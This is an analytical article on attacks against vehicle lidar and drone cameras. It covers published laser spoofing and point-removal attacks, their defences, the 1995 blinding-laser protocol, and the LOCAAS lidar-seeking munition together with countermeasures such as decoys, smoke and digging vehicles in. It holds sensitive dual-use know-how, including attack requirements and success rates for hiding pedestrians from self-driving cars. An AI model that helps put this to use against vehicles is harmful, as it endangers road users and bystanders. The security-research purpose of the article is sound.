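*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) described the first attacks of this kind. The researchers placed a car lidar a metre from a wall, picked up its pulses and sent back delayed copies, which created false walls at 40, 50 and 70 m. They could not place a phantom closer than about 20 m because their equipment took time to respond, and a lidar reads a later return as a more distant object. The lidar's built-in software classed the false walls as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars, but tracked them poorly, giving one wall three different identity numbers within half a second.

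The researchers ran no outdoor or long-range tests. They expected a moving car to be harder to attack, partly because a lidar's beams spread apart with distance. At 100 m, neighbouring beams are about 1.5 m apart, so a small receiver often catches none of them and the attacker cannot tell when to send pulses back.

Petit and colleagues also listed most of the defences that later teams discuss. A lidar could vary the time between its pulses unpredictably. It could occasionally skip a pulse but keep listening, since any signal it detected then must come from another source. It could measure each direction several times and reject results that disagree, but taking four measurements per direction would cut the scan rate to a quarter. It could also stop listening sooner after each pulse, which leaves less time for false light to arrive, but halving the listening time would halve the maximum range.

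*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a laser attack that hides real objects instead of adding phantom ones. The laser placed false points just in front of a 16-laser Velodyne lidar, which recorded them in place of the real ones. The driving software's minimum-distance filter then discarded the false points. In one test, a pedestrian walking in front of a parked car vanished from the point cloud for about 17 seconds. In another, a person drove the car towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, starting 5 m away, while a tracking device followed the lidar. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points with a success rate of 92.7%, and all of them with a success rate of 83.6%.

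Adding a camera did not help much. Cao and colleagues applied the same removal to recorded traffic scenes and ran three programs that combine camera and lidar. The programs detected between 63% and 80% of the pedestrians without the attack and at most 4% with it. One program reports an object only if the camera's detection and the lidar's detection overlap, so removing the lidar points was enough to make it miss the pedestrian. The same rule would have rejected the phantom car above the mirrored road sheet.

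The team tested the consequences only in a simulator, where a car driven by the Apollo program sped up to 32 km/h and hit the obstacle. The car could crash even when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the drive, because it was by then going too fast to stop.

### Random timing and fingerprints

All of this work used older lidars that fire at regular, predictable moments. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) examined nine models, six of them recent, to see whether the earlier findings applied to newer lidars. With better optics and electronics, they could inject more than 6,000 points into the 16-laser Velodyne, compared with about ten in the first such attacks. That was enough to draw a car or a person, but the Velodyne was the only lidar on which they could draw a chosen shape. An older 32-laser model from the same maker fires two lasers at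 once, so false points always came in pairs at the same distance.

Random pulse timing prevented attackers from arranging false points into chosen shapes on the newer sensors. To place a false point at 20 m, the attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. If the lidar shifts each pulse by an unpredictable amount δ, the point lands c × δ ÷ 2 from the intended place, where c is the speed of light. Because δ changes from pulse to pulse, the points scatter, and a false car spread over 30 m no longer looks like a car. The measured standard deviation of this scatter ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m across five lidars.

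To estimate the effect on driving software, they added the measured scatter to simulated cars and ran five object detectors trained on KITTI, a collection of German road scenes. Without random timing, the detectors reported the false car in 80 to 100% of cases. With it, the average for each detector fell to between 16% and 34%. One of the detector designs, when trained on another collection, nuScenes, still reported a car every time because it had learned to recognise one from as few as ten points. Random timing therefore protects most systems from injection, but a very sensitive detector may still be fooled.

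Random timing gives less protection against attacks that hide real objects. A continuous stream of false pulses doesn't have to match the lidar's timing, because some pulse will arrive during every measurement. The random timing scatters the points slightly differently, which doesn't matter to an attacker who wants them scattered. On two of the newer lidars with random timing, the stream displaced 80% and 91% of the points in the attacked area. Outdoors, it hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

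The exception was an Ouster lidar, which lost only 28 points because it uses a wavelength of 865 nanometres. Most car lidars use 905, and the team had no suitable laser for the Ouster. An opponent could look for one, so the different wavelength makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. That still matters on a battlefield where several kinds of lidar are in use.

Pulse fingerprinting is the better protection against attacks that remove points. A fingerprinted lidar made by Hesai sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the gap between them, and accepts a return only if two pulses arrive with the right gap. Under the stream of false pulses, it lost about 2% of its points, where pairs of false pulses happened to match the gap.

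Those few points help an attacker more in creating a false object than in hiding a real one. Sato and colleagues estimated that if about 100 false points get through, success at fooling the detectors with a phantom car falls by only 3% on average. Success at hiding a real car falls by 63%, because removing 100 points leaves most of the car in place. Random timing therefore suits a designer who worries mainly about false obstacles, and fingerprinting suits one who worries about hidden obstacles.

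Makers could make the fingerprint harder to match by sending more pulses, but this conflicts with eye safety. Doubling the number of equally strong pulses doubles the laser power entering the eye of anyone standing in front of the car, and car lidars already operate near the legal limit. Makers could instead divide the same energy among more pulses, but this shortens the range. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so if the lidar has to detect each pulse separately, splitting one pulse into two cuts a 100 m range to about 71 m, and splitting it into four cuts it to 50 m. Eye-safety limits don't constrain the attacker, though concern for bystanders might.

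### The road test of 2025

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of removal on a fast car and adapts the attack to fingerprinted lidars. A denser stream of pulses is more likely to contain a pair with the right gap, but the attacking laser overheats and weakens if it fires that fast continuously. The team therefore concentrated the pulses on the brief moments when the lidar scans the object to be hidden. To do this, an attacker must know roughly how the lidar scans and have a receiver that picks up its light. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted lidars, the adapted attack removed 96% to 100% of the points in a window wide enough for a pedestrian.

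For the road test, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road at 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The attacking device stood 2 m from the lane and tracked the car from about 110 m. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 m from the device, where the car would reach the pedestrian first. The team tested one lidar with random timing and one with fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The team reports these misses as successful attacks or as failed detections. The attacked runs in the table are those at 60 km/h.

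| Distance to the pedestrian (m) | Random timing, no attack | Random timing, attacked | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

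For the lidar with random timing, the software normally detected the pedestrian at every distance between 10 and 40 m. Under attack, it missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. The team gives 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detects a person there can't stop in time. The attack was no less reliable at higher speeds.

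The evidence from the fingerprinted lidar is weaker. Beyond 50 m the attack clearly worked, since the software always detected the pedestrian without it and never did with it. Between 20 and 30 m, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success at close range to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light. That may be right, but the software was so unreliable at that range that it would have been hard to see much of an effect. The figures also rest on few measurements. At 60 km/h a car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, so if the lidar scanned ten times a second, each figure for the attacked runs comes from about two dozen scans.

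No software was driving in these runs. The team tested a complete driving system separately, at night, on a small vehicle run by an older version of Autoware. Its 32-laser Velodyne had neither random timing nor fingerprinting. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the dummy at 5 km/h, a limit the team set to protect its equipment. When the team injected a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped from speeds of up to 15 km/h and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. By contrast, the car that braked for its own reflection in a mirror usually moved off within a second.

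The 60 km/h result and the collision therefore come from different vehicles, lidars and software. Nobody has shown that a fast car relying on the first lidar would also hit an obstacle, though it is reasonable to expect so. The test conditions were also favourable. The road was straight, flat and closed to others, and the team knew the lidar's height in advance, information it needed because its device turned only from side to side. The team argues that cars reach high speeds mainly on straight, flat roads, which is fair for motorways but not for military vehicles on tracks and in fields.

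### Detecting the attack and recovering the scene

Sato and colleagues recommend the newer lidars with stronger randomness and fingerprinting, and they want driving systems to detect when a sensor has stopped being useful. A removal attack suddenly scatters the points in one part of the view at random, which a program that measures disorder in the point cloud could recognise. The vehicle could then slow down, as a human driver would. The researchers are less hopeful about adding sensors, because a second lidar usually covers a different area and an attacker could target it with one more device. Cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors have weaknesses of their own.

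*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this work, adds a detector. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) reports that it looks for the frequency signature that an attack leaves in the lidar's raw timing data, and that such a detector can raise an alarm but cannot recover a return that false light has replaced. An alarm may be enough for a car, because it can pull over. But if a supply truck stops whenever its alarm sounds, an enemy can stop it with a laser as well as with a smoke screen.

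Cao and colleagues had proposed two other checks for their form of removal. One looks for "shadows", empty patches that no visible object explains, and it caught 91.2% of attacks while passing 82.5% of normal cases. The other examines the points by horizontal direction and caught every attack with almost no false alarms. Both worked well against points pushed too close to the sensor, but they may not work against a stream that scatters the points, because it leaves a different trace.

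Two teams with members at Keio University in Japan, where much of the attack research took place, tried in 2026 to preserve the real measurements instead. Nonaka and colleagues built a lidar chip that varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. A returning pair counts only if both match:

|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

Here τ and ε are small tolerances. The ratio stays the same in the returning light because both pulses hit the same surface within a fraction of a microsecond. If the lidar sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3 and the surface returns a millionth of each, the ratio is still 5 to 3. False pulses that happen to match the gap will usually have the wrong ratio. The method needs no extra pulses, which avoids much of the conflict with eye safety, though the weaker pulse of each pair probably limits the range.

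The team attacked its prototype indoors with a pedestrian 40 m away. All measurements failed without the new check, and 73% survived with it. However, the team scanned the scene twice with pulses of different strength and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, instead of running it live on the chip. It tested only the original stream, not the version adapted to fingerprinting. It also notes that the check would not stop an attacker who sends the lidar's own pulses back. A mirror gets past the check for the same reason.

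*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a part of the signal lidars normally discard. A lidar usually keeps only the distance of the highest peak in the light it receives, but during jamming the real reflection is often still there as a smaller peak. Many modern lidars also measure in several directions at once, and a jamming beam is wide enough to reach all their receivers. The false pulses therefore look the same in all of those directions, while the real reflections differ because the objects are at different distances.

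Averaging the signals and subtracting the average recovered less than half of the points in simulation. A neural network trained to mark the false pulses recovered 82% to 90%. The team trained it only on simulated attacks, with irregular pulse timing so that it would not depend on a steady rhythm. On a real lidar that a large manufacturer had helped to build, the network recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had hidden when the sensor stood still, and 73% in drives at up to 30 km/h. The team had no attack-free recording of the drives, so it marked the vehicles by hand. The network needs raw signals that ordinary lidars do not output. It processed about 32 scans a second on one of the most powerful consumer graphics cards, which a small robot could not easily carry or power.

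These defences deal with objects on the road, but localization needs protection too. The attack in *SLAMSpoof* (2025) disturbed a lidar-equipped robot's position estimate during a long drive by targeting places where scan matching is weak. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack with moving false points that works in many kinds of surroundings, and a defence that compares the lidar's result with data from the motion sensors. An abrupt jump in position that the motion sensors did not detect is a strong sign of an attack. The *D-SLAMSpoof* attack relies on the attacker knowing the lidar's scan pattern, so random timing should limit it.

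### Would it work in a war?

A laser attack requires much more than smoke, which works whichever lidar the enemy has, or a mirror, which mainly requires knowing the robot's route. The attacker needs a laser of the right wavelength and a clear line of sight to the lidar, and must keep the beam on it as it moves. Against a fingerprinted lidar, the attacker must also know roughly how it scans. The device that Sato and colleagues built cost about $2,300, and they ran it with a further $11,400 of laboratory instruments and a laptop. An army could easily afford this, but it is far more expensive than $60 worth of mirrors.

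Terrain would hinder an attacker more than cost would. At 100 m, an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 m. A truck on a rutted track pitches and rolls, which moves its lidar up and down, and trees, walls and other vehicles interrupt the beam. Road dust would weaken the attack, but it would weaken the lidar's own measurements more, because the lidar's light crosses the cloud twice and the attacking light crosses it once.

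The device also has to be close to its target. All the road results come from within about 110 m, and a soldier who can keep a truck in view at that distance could usually attack it with an ordinary weapon. The device found the car by detecting light from the car's lidar, and an enemy could find the device in much the same way, since its beam, though invisible to the eye, is bright to a night-vision camera.

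A laser attack makes most sense where shooting is not an option or where stopping a vehicle is more useful than damaging it. A false wall could hold a driverless convoy on a road, as it did the test vehicle, and leave nothing behind for investigators. A removal attack could hide a barricade until a truck hits it. Both attacks would also work for peacetime sabotage, when nobody expects an attack. Trucks that also carry radar, as Oshkosh's do, should still detect a large metal obstacle, though none of these tests included radar.

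The nearest military equivalent may be a device that protects one valuable place, such as a gate or a bridge, where vehicles must approach along a known line and a defender could set up the beam in advance. The defender would still have to know which lidar the enemy uses. Unlike smoke, the device could also become obsolete, because the next lidar model might have a different wavelength or a better fingerprint.

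### Dazzling drone cameras

Most strike drones navigate and aim by camera, so a laser meant for them has to affect the camera's image. Dazzling a camera is technically simpler than spoofing a lidar, because a camera collects light continuously and the attacker doesn't have to match any timing or know how the sensor scans. A bright enough beam within the camera's range of wavelengths overloads part or all of the image.

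Petit and colleagues also tested this on a driver-assistance camera. Small lasers and lamps a metre or two away washed out part of the picture, and one laser kept the camera from recovering for as long as it shone. In a live trial, the camera system did not detect the vehicle ahead while the laser was on. But the beam was only about 1.5 mm wide at half a metre, so a person would have struggled to keep it on the camera lens of a moving car. Military dazzlers have wider beams, which makes them easier to aim but spreads their power over a larger area.

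The US Navy has fitted some destroyers with ODIN, a laser meant to dazzle the sensors of drones. Little about its performance is public. A ship has advantages over a platoon, including plenty of electrical power, good tracking equipment and an open view of the sky.

On land, a drone diving at a vehicle has to keep its camera pointed at the target, so a dazzler on the vehicle shines straight into the lens. But a drone at 100 km/h covers the last 50 m in under two seconds, and if the picture disappears then, the drone may keep going and hit the vehicle. The beam therefore has to take effect earlier, when the drone appears smaller and is harder to find. It also does nothing to a second drone filming from the side.

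When a laser dazzles a camera, the pilot's screen turns white and the pilot knows that something is wrong, but software may not detect a plausible false wall in its lidar data. To dazzle a drone with several cameras, the attacker must hit several lenses, and a filter can block particular wavelengths by day, as Petit and colleagues suggest. A visible or near-infrared laser should not dazzle a thermal camera, which works at much longer wavelengths, so a drone with both visible-light and thermal cameras is much harder to blind with one laser.

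### What the 1995 protocol forbids

Lasers that can overload a camera may also injure eyes. States adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in October 1995 as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it came into force in 1998. It forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of several purposes. States that have joined it also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

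The ban on blinding laser weapons covers only permanent blindness, which the protocol defines as severe and incurable loss of sight in both eyes, so it does not prohibit a weapon that dazzles a person for a few seconds. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses, but not eyes behind binoculars or a telescopic sight. It also excludes blindness that occurs as a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment.

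A laser aimed at a robot's lidar or a drone's camera is therefore lawful under the protocol, as long as it wasn't designed to blind people. Soldiers who use one still have to take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding anyone, including training. This duty matters most for attacks on lidar, because people can't see 905-nanometre light and so don't blink or look away. During the road test, everyone the beam might reach wore protective goggles. In a convoy that follows a crewed truck, like the one in Oshkosh's project, the driver is near the beam without goggles.

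## LOCAAS: a munition that searched for targets with lidar

The American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) used lidar to choose targets, whereas trucks and mapping robots use it to navigate. LOCAAS was a *loitering munition*, a small aircraft with a warhead that searches an area until it finds a target, and its developers first intended it to attack without human approval. It navigated by GPS and motion sensors, so smoke could not throw it off course. To escape, a vehicle only had to be unrecognizable to the lidar while the munition flew past.

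### A single pass over most places

The work began in 1990 as a joint Army and Air Force project in which lidar competed with radar and with a combination of radar and thermal imaging, according to *Background*, a 1998 Air Force briefing slide archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The lidar version became the weapon. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, a reference entry last updated in 2006, describes an aircraft 79 cm long that weighed 45 kg, flew at 370 km/h on a small jet engine and could search for about half an hour from a height of 230 m. Its warhead could form a long rod, a compact slug or a spray of fragments, and the seeker chose among them according to how hard the target was.

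The Air Force wanted a weapon cheap enough to use in large numbers. FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* gives the goal as less than $30,000 each, in 1994 dollars, for 12,000 units. It lists the targets as missile launchers, air-defence systems and armoured vehicles. One munition was to search 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres. It would fly 185 km in half an hour at full speed, so to cover that area it would have to search a strip about 600 m wide and pass over most places only once.

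Colonel Thomas Masiello, who headed the Air Force laboratory's munitions directorate, described the intended use in *Lockheed Martin's LOCAAS Successful in Flight Test* (2002). The crew would load a flight plan, and the munition would "take out any planned targets that appear in that predetermined area".

### Matching a shape to a stored vehicle

The flight reports do not describe the recognition software, but engineers described comparable systems in the same years. The process runs roughly as follows:

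1. The seeker sweeps its beam across the ground and measures a distance in each direction.
2. The software turns each measurement into a position: point = p + R × u. Here p is the munition's own position, R is the measured distance and u is an arrow one metre long in the direction of the beam. The scene now has real dimensions, so a vehicle is 7 m long whether it is near or far.
3. The software works out where the ground is and looks for objects of about the right size that rise above it.
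4. It compares each object with stored three-dimensional models, turning and shifting each model until it fits as well as possible.
5. If the best fit is good enough, it accepts the object as that type of vehicle. Otherwise the munition flies on.

The fourth step is the hardest because vehicles change shape. In *Automated identification and classification of land vehicles in 3D LADAR data*, Sobel, Douglas and Ettinger (2004) used detailed computer models with moving parts, so that their program could determine how a vehicle's parts were turned as well as which way it faced. In *Mobile target ladar ATR system*, Hodge, DeKruger and Park (2001) reported that their program identified vehicles with at least 200 measured points on them, seldom confused one type with another and never mistook the background for a vehicle. On a tank seen from above, 200 points would be about 35 cm apart, close enough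 to show the turret but little of its detail.

The argument for identifying vehicles by shape is that shape is hard to change without spoiling the vehicle. Kamerman (1996), in *Laser radar signals the civilian sector*, points out that a pink tank with yellow spots is still a tank. A camera records reflected light, which changes with paint, shadow and the angle of the sun. A thermal camera records heat, which changes when a tank is wet, dirty or has its engine running, and programs that search thermal images confused tanks with warm rocks, oil drums and cows. A flare is hotter than any engine, but it isn't shaped like a launcher. Bankman, Rogala and Pavek (2001), in *Laser Radar in Ballistic Missile Defense*, proposed lidar for interceptors because decoys and flares were making radar and infrared sensors less reliable.

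Kamerman also argues that lidar copes well with a half-hidden vehicle, because the hidden part gives no points, which lowers the quality of the best match but does not move it to the wrong place. That is true, but the munition still needs a minimum score for accepting a match. If the software expects 200 points on a launcher and requires 70% of them to fit, it will reject a launcher whose rear half is under a tree, which yields only about 100. Lowering the minimum to 40% would let the software accept that launcher, but also more lorries with similar cabs. Kamerman, who worked for a company that built laser radars, lists turning turrets and the kit that crews hang on tanks as problems for cameras, but both also change the shape that lidar measures.

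### The test flights

By 1998 an unpowered version had made three flights. On the last, Warwick reported in the magazine Flight International, a light aircraft released the glider 1.8 km from a Scud ballistic missile launcher that stood among tanks, and the glider selected the launcher. It carried no warhead, but the company said it would have scored a direct hit. The flight showed that recognition could work in the air, though the problem was fairly easy. A Scud launcher is about 13 m long and a tank's hull about 7 m, so length alone is largely enough to distinguish them. Picking out the launcher among lorries of the same length would have been harder.

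The powered version followed. In 1999 its makers recorded lidar images of military vehicles in New Mexico and tested a new seeker from a tower in Alabama, according to Lockheed Martin (2000). The Air Force then carried the seeker on aircraft in four series of flights and used the recordings to assess the recognition software. Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006), in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system*, call these data "sequestered", which normally means the software's developers do not see them beforehand. Such recordings can be better evidence than a free flight because one aircraft can pass over many vehicles from many directions. Savage and colleagues also report three free flights in which the munition found, identified and tracked ground vehicles.

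In the first trial of the complete weapon, in March 2003, LOCAAS searched for a target by itself and destroyed it. Lockheed Martin (2003) describes a test that October in which the munition picked out the intended target from several "confuser" vehicles and photographed it with a camera that replaced the warhead. The release does not name the types of vehicle, so it is hard to judge how alike they were.

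These results are encouraging and few. Even if every attempt had succeeded, three successes in three flights would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37%. The number of mistakes also matters more for a weapon that searches a wide area. If the software wrongly accepted one harmless object in every 100 square kilometres, the chance of at least one mistake in an area A would be

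1 − exp(−A ÷ 100)

That is 68% over the full 113 square kilometres and 18% over 20 square kilometres around a reported position. The Air Force knew about this problem. FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, another slide from 1998, calls for advanced software to limit false alarms in wide-area search. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2002), an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, found that munitions attack the wrong object less often when they classify a target together.

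An October 2005 flight test added a human operator. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) reports that the munition flew more than 74 km in about 15 minutes, searching with its lidar and sending back what it found over a commercial satellite link. An Air Force operator with a laptop then redirected it to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range, and could also have called off the attack. Three simulated munitions took part in the attack as well. The vehicle's approximate position came from simulated reconnaissance sensors, so the flight mainly tested the satellite link and the redirection of the munition in flight.

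Whether an operator could catch a mistaken identification depends on what the operator receives. SpaceWar describes map positions, vehicle types and the state of the weapon, but mentions no picture of the target. If the software labels a wooden mock-up as a launcher, an operator who gets only the label and the position has nothing to check the label against. Checking also takes time, and at 370 km/h the munition covers a kilometre in about ten seconds.

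None of the flight accounts mentions smoke, a decoy, a camouflage net, a dug-in vehicle or an altered shape. The confuser vehicles tested whether the software could tell one vehicle from another, not whether it could find one whose crew was trying to hide it. According to FAS, the programme called for at least three four-week series of carried-seeker tests in different places, including tests of performance against countermeasures already in use or soon to be. The *Supplemental Information Annex*, part of the Air Force's request for bids, called for the seeker to be judged on realistic missions and had a classified appendix. Any results against countermeasures may well be classified too, and the public evidence covers only vehicles standing in the open.

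### Four ways to hide from a smart weapon

In 1992, two years after work on LOCAAS began, US Army Materiel Command's Smart Weapons Management Office produced the *AMC-SWMO Countermeasures Study*, a guide to the countermeasures such a weapon would face. Guided weapons had done well enough in the Gulf War that the office expected opponents to work on defeating them. The study sorted weapons into guided ones, which need an operator; "smart" ones, which find targets but hardly distinguish between them; and "brilliant" ones, which would pick out particular types. The office still regarded the brilliant kind, which LOCAAS was an attempt to build, as notional.

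The office grouped countermeasures into four classes. It wrote mostly about thermal and radar seekers, so the last column of the table is an inference from how lidar works.

| Class | Examples from the study | Likely effect on a lidar that matches shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altered signatures | paint, nets, foliage, redirected exhaust | little from paint or exhaust; nets and foliage blur the outline |
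| Decoys | flares, heated plates, reflectors, mock-ups | little from flares or plates; a full-size mock-up may pass |
| Obscurants | smoke, dust, chaff | missing returns, and false ones from the cloud |
| Jammers and directed energy | lasers, radio and microwave emitters | overwritten returns, or an overloaded or damaged detector |

The study warned that lidar and other sensors that identify a target by its height or profile may perform far worse when crews dig the vehicle in. A tank 2.3 m high in a pit 1.5 m deep rises only 80 cm above the surrounding ground, and if the pit is narrow, a lidar looking down at a slant gets few points from the sides. The turret still shows, so software with a model of the turret alone might recognise the tank, but it would make more mistakes. Armies dig vehicles in to protect them from shells, and did so long before smart weapons existed. The office called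 such measures baseline countermeasures, which a weapon will meet even if the enemy has not thought about its sensor.

Nets are a less certain countermeasure. The office thought people generally overstated how well foliage and nets work against thermal and radar sensors. Some lidar beams strike the net and others pass through the gaps, so the point cloud contains the loose shape of the net with parts of a vehicle inside it. Lidar developers later proposed combining views from several angles to see more through the gaps, but a munition making a single pass has little chance to do this.

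LOCAAS carried only a lidar seeker, so a wooden or inflatable mock-up had to match little more than a launcher's shape. It needed no engine heat, because the seeker did not measure heat. The office's general rule was that every additional property a seeker measures makes a convincing decoy more expensive. Suppose one launcher stands among three good mock-ups, and four munitions each attack one of the four objects at random. Each munition has a 25% chance of choosing the launcher, and the chance that at least one does is 68%. The attacker uses four munitions, and the defender loses at most three mock-ups.

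Smoke affects the munition differently from a robot on the road. The near side of a cloud may produce false points, but they will seldom fit the model of a launcher, so the software should reject them. The bigger problem is the returns that the smoke blocks. According to the study's figures, common battlefield smokes block light at 1.06 micrometres, the wavelength of a widely used solid-state laser, about one third to two thirds as strongly as visible light. At half the strength, the lidar has no advantage over the eye, because its light has to cross the cloud twice. For example, if 5% of visible light gets through the smoke in one crossing, 5% of the laser light survives the round trip.

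A vehicle also needs to hide only briefly, because the munition passes over most places once, but it is hard for the crew to know when. The office pointed out that launching smoke at the last moment depends on detecting the weapon first, and an aircraft 79 cm long gives little warning.

The same short warning protects the munition from lasers. When researchers jammed car lidars on a road, their equipment was already in place and the cars moved at up to 60 km/h along a known lane. A munition at 370 km/h could come from any side. If a laser did hit the seeker, the optics would concentrate its light on the detector. The office said this could cause a temporary failure, which it called "dazing", or permanent damage at higher power. It rated directed-energy weapons as possible but not yet expected, the lowest of its three categories of likelihood.

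The categories depend on what counts as a vulnerability. A weapon is vulnerable only if it is susceptible to a countermeasure, an opponent can build and intends to use that countermeasure, and the battlefield gives them the opportunity. The office gave the example of a coarse wire mesh above a vehicle, which might set off a munition early but would not count as exploiting a vulnerability unless some army planned to use it. Tanks in Ukraine now carry such cages against drones. A cage also changes the outline that a lidar would compare with its stored model of a tank, so a countermeasure to one weapon can accidentally weaken another.

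### Hardening the weapon

The office's remedies for these weaknesses have drawbacks that are especially serious for a cheap munition. More transmitter power helps a lidar detect a dark or partly hidden vehicle, but doubling the range in clear air takes four times the power. A filter can block a hostile laser of another colour, but it has to let through the lidar's own wavelength, so a laser at that wavelength can still interfere. Storing more views of each target helps the munition recognise vehicles whose shape has been altered, but each extra view also gives a harmless object another chance to match. If one stored view wrongly matches one object in a thousand, ten unrelated views will wrongly match about one in a hundred.

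Software is easier to change than a sensor. From 1989 the Army required every munition that recognises targets to be reprogrammable unless headquarters granted an exception. If crews welded frames to their launchers, engineers could add the new shape to the software. The office warned that this works only when someone reports the new shape in time and finds out what the munitions hit. It also wanted designers to leave half the processor's capacity free for later additions.

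Some of its advice required no change to the weapon. An army could first shell a column with ordinary ammunition to strip away the decoys, or use weapons with different sensors together, since a crew can carry only so many kinds of smoke. It could also match the direction of attack to the column's defenses. Decoys make a column easier to locate, so munitions can fly along it and use the extra time to sort real vehicles from false ones. If the column is well hidden and harder to locate, munitions can cross it at right angles to reduce the chance of missing it entirely.

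These methods suit a weapon meant for many targets. In one of the office's examples, a munition detects every vehicle in the open and none of the camouflaged ones. If a fifth of the vehicles in each group are camouflaged, it still finds many to attack. A munition searching for a single missile launcher has no other target to attack, and the launcher's crew has more reason than most to hide it.

The office also insisted that a detection rate means little without the matching false alarm rate, because a designer can always improve one by worsening the other. The published accounts of the LOCAAS flights include neither rate.

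### How the programme ended

Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled. The published accounts describe two earlier difficulties, but none gives an official reason for the cancellation.

In about 2000, Flight International reported that Lockheed Martin was urging the Air Force to extend the $33 million LOCAAS demonstration to 2003 for about $15 million more. The company said this would bridge a funding gap, save $300 million by skipping a development phase and bring the weapon into service in 2007, three years early. The Air Force was then reviewing LOCAAS alongside a small bomb from Boeing. In 2006 it fielded a Boeing small bomb that glides to given coordinates and does not search for targets.

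The other difficulty was the weapon's autonomy. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* explains that the company added the satellite link because an attack with no possibility of human intervention is undesirable in many tactical situations. The link allowed intervention, but it removed part of the weapon's appeal by making it depend on a radio connection that an opponent could try to jam. In September 2006, almost a year after the flight with the operator, the Air Force had still not decided whether to buy the weapon.

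Development of the seeker continued for a while after LOCAAS ended. Lockheed Martin (2004) announced that the Army had chosen the seeker's technology for a Loitering Attack Munition, part of a missile system that the Army cancelled in 2010. Research on the recognition method also continued. In *3D automatic target recognition for future LIDAR missiles*, Kechagias-Stamatis, Aouf and Richardson (2016) worked on matching in real time with a single stored view of each target. This saves computing but gives the software less to compare when a crew has changed the vehicle's shape.

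## The robot's own light: detection by the enemy and sensing without lidar

A lidar has to light up everything it measures, so an enemy with a suitable camera can detect the robot by its light. This hardly mattered for LOCAAS, because a crew has little time to respond to a munition flying at 370 km/h. But a supply truck or a walking robot moves slowly and sends out laser pulses for hours. Anyone who spots the light can locate the robot and then decide how to blind it.

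### How far away the light shows

DARPA wrote in *Invisible Headlights*, a 2020 call for research proposals, that an opponent may detect a robot's emissions kilometres beyond the distance at which the sensor is useful. Direct light is far stronger than a reflection, as with a laser aimed at the sensor. Suppose a lidar measures a wall 100 m away that reflects half the light. If one of its pulses strikes an observer's lens 2 km away, and that lens is the same size as the lidar's, it collects about 20,000 times as much light as the lidar gets back from the wall.

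This estimate assumes clear air and a direct hit, and hits are rarer at long range. If a car lidar's beams are 1.5 m apart at 100 m, they are 30 m apart at 2 km, where each is about 2 m wide. On a smooth road, many observers would be in a gap between beams. On a rough track, a robot that pitches by one degree sweeps its beams through 35 m at that distance. Sunlight also makes the flash harder to see in a camera image, so it is easier to detect at night.

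Hecla considers most mapping lidars detectable with simple equipment and points to the laser detectors that motorists buy to avoid speeding fines. He warns that detection can reveal the scanner's position and prompt the other side to hide its equipment.

The equipment a soldier needs to detect a robot's lidar depends on the wavelength. According to Sensors Unlimited, which makes infrared cameras, current night-vision goggles show lasers at 850 and 1,060 nanometres but not at 1,550. Most car lidars use 905 nanometres, which falls between the first two, so they should show up as well. An ordinary platoon would miss a 1,550-nanometre lidar, but it appears bright to short-wave infrared cameras, the kind the company sells, so an army that issues them could detect it.

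An observer may be able to detect a lidar without seeing the sensor. *Event Camera and LiDAR based Human Tracking for Adverse Lighting Conditions* (2023) describes a civilian experiment with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The camera was mounted directly below a lidar and picked up the lidar's infrared light on the surroundings, most strongly on reflective vests and signs. Scattered light is much fainter than the direct beam, so detection would work only at short range. In a dark building, though, a robot approaching a corner might light up the opposite wall before the robot came into view.

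Early detection makes the other countermeasures easier. A robot moving at 5 metres a second takes more than three minutes to reach an observer who spots it 1 km away, and a generator like the US Army's M75 needs 95 seconds to form a smoke screen. In the 2025 road test, the attacking laser tracked the car by the infrared light from the car's lidar. An observer who records that light also learns its wavelength, and therefore which laser to use.

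### Measuring distance from heat

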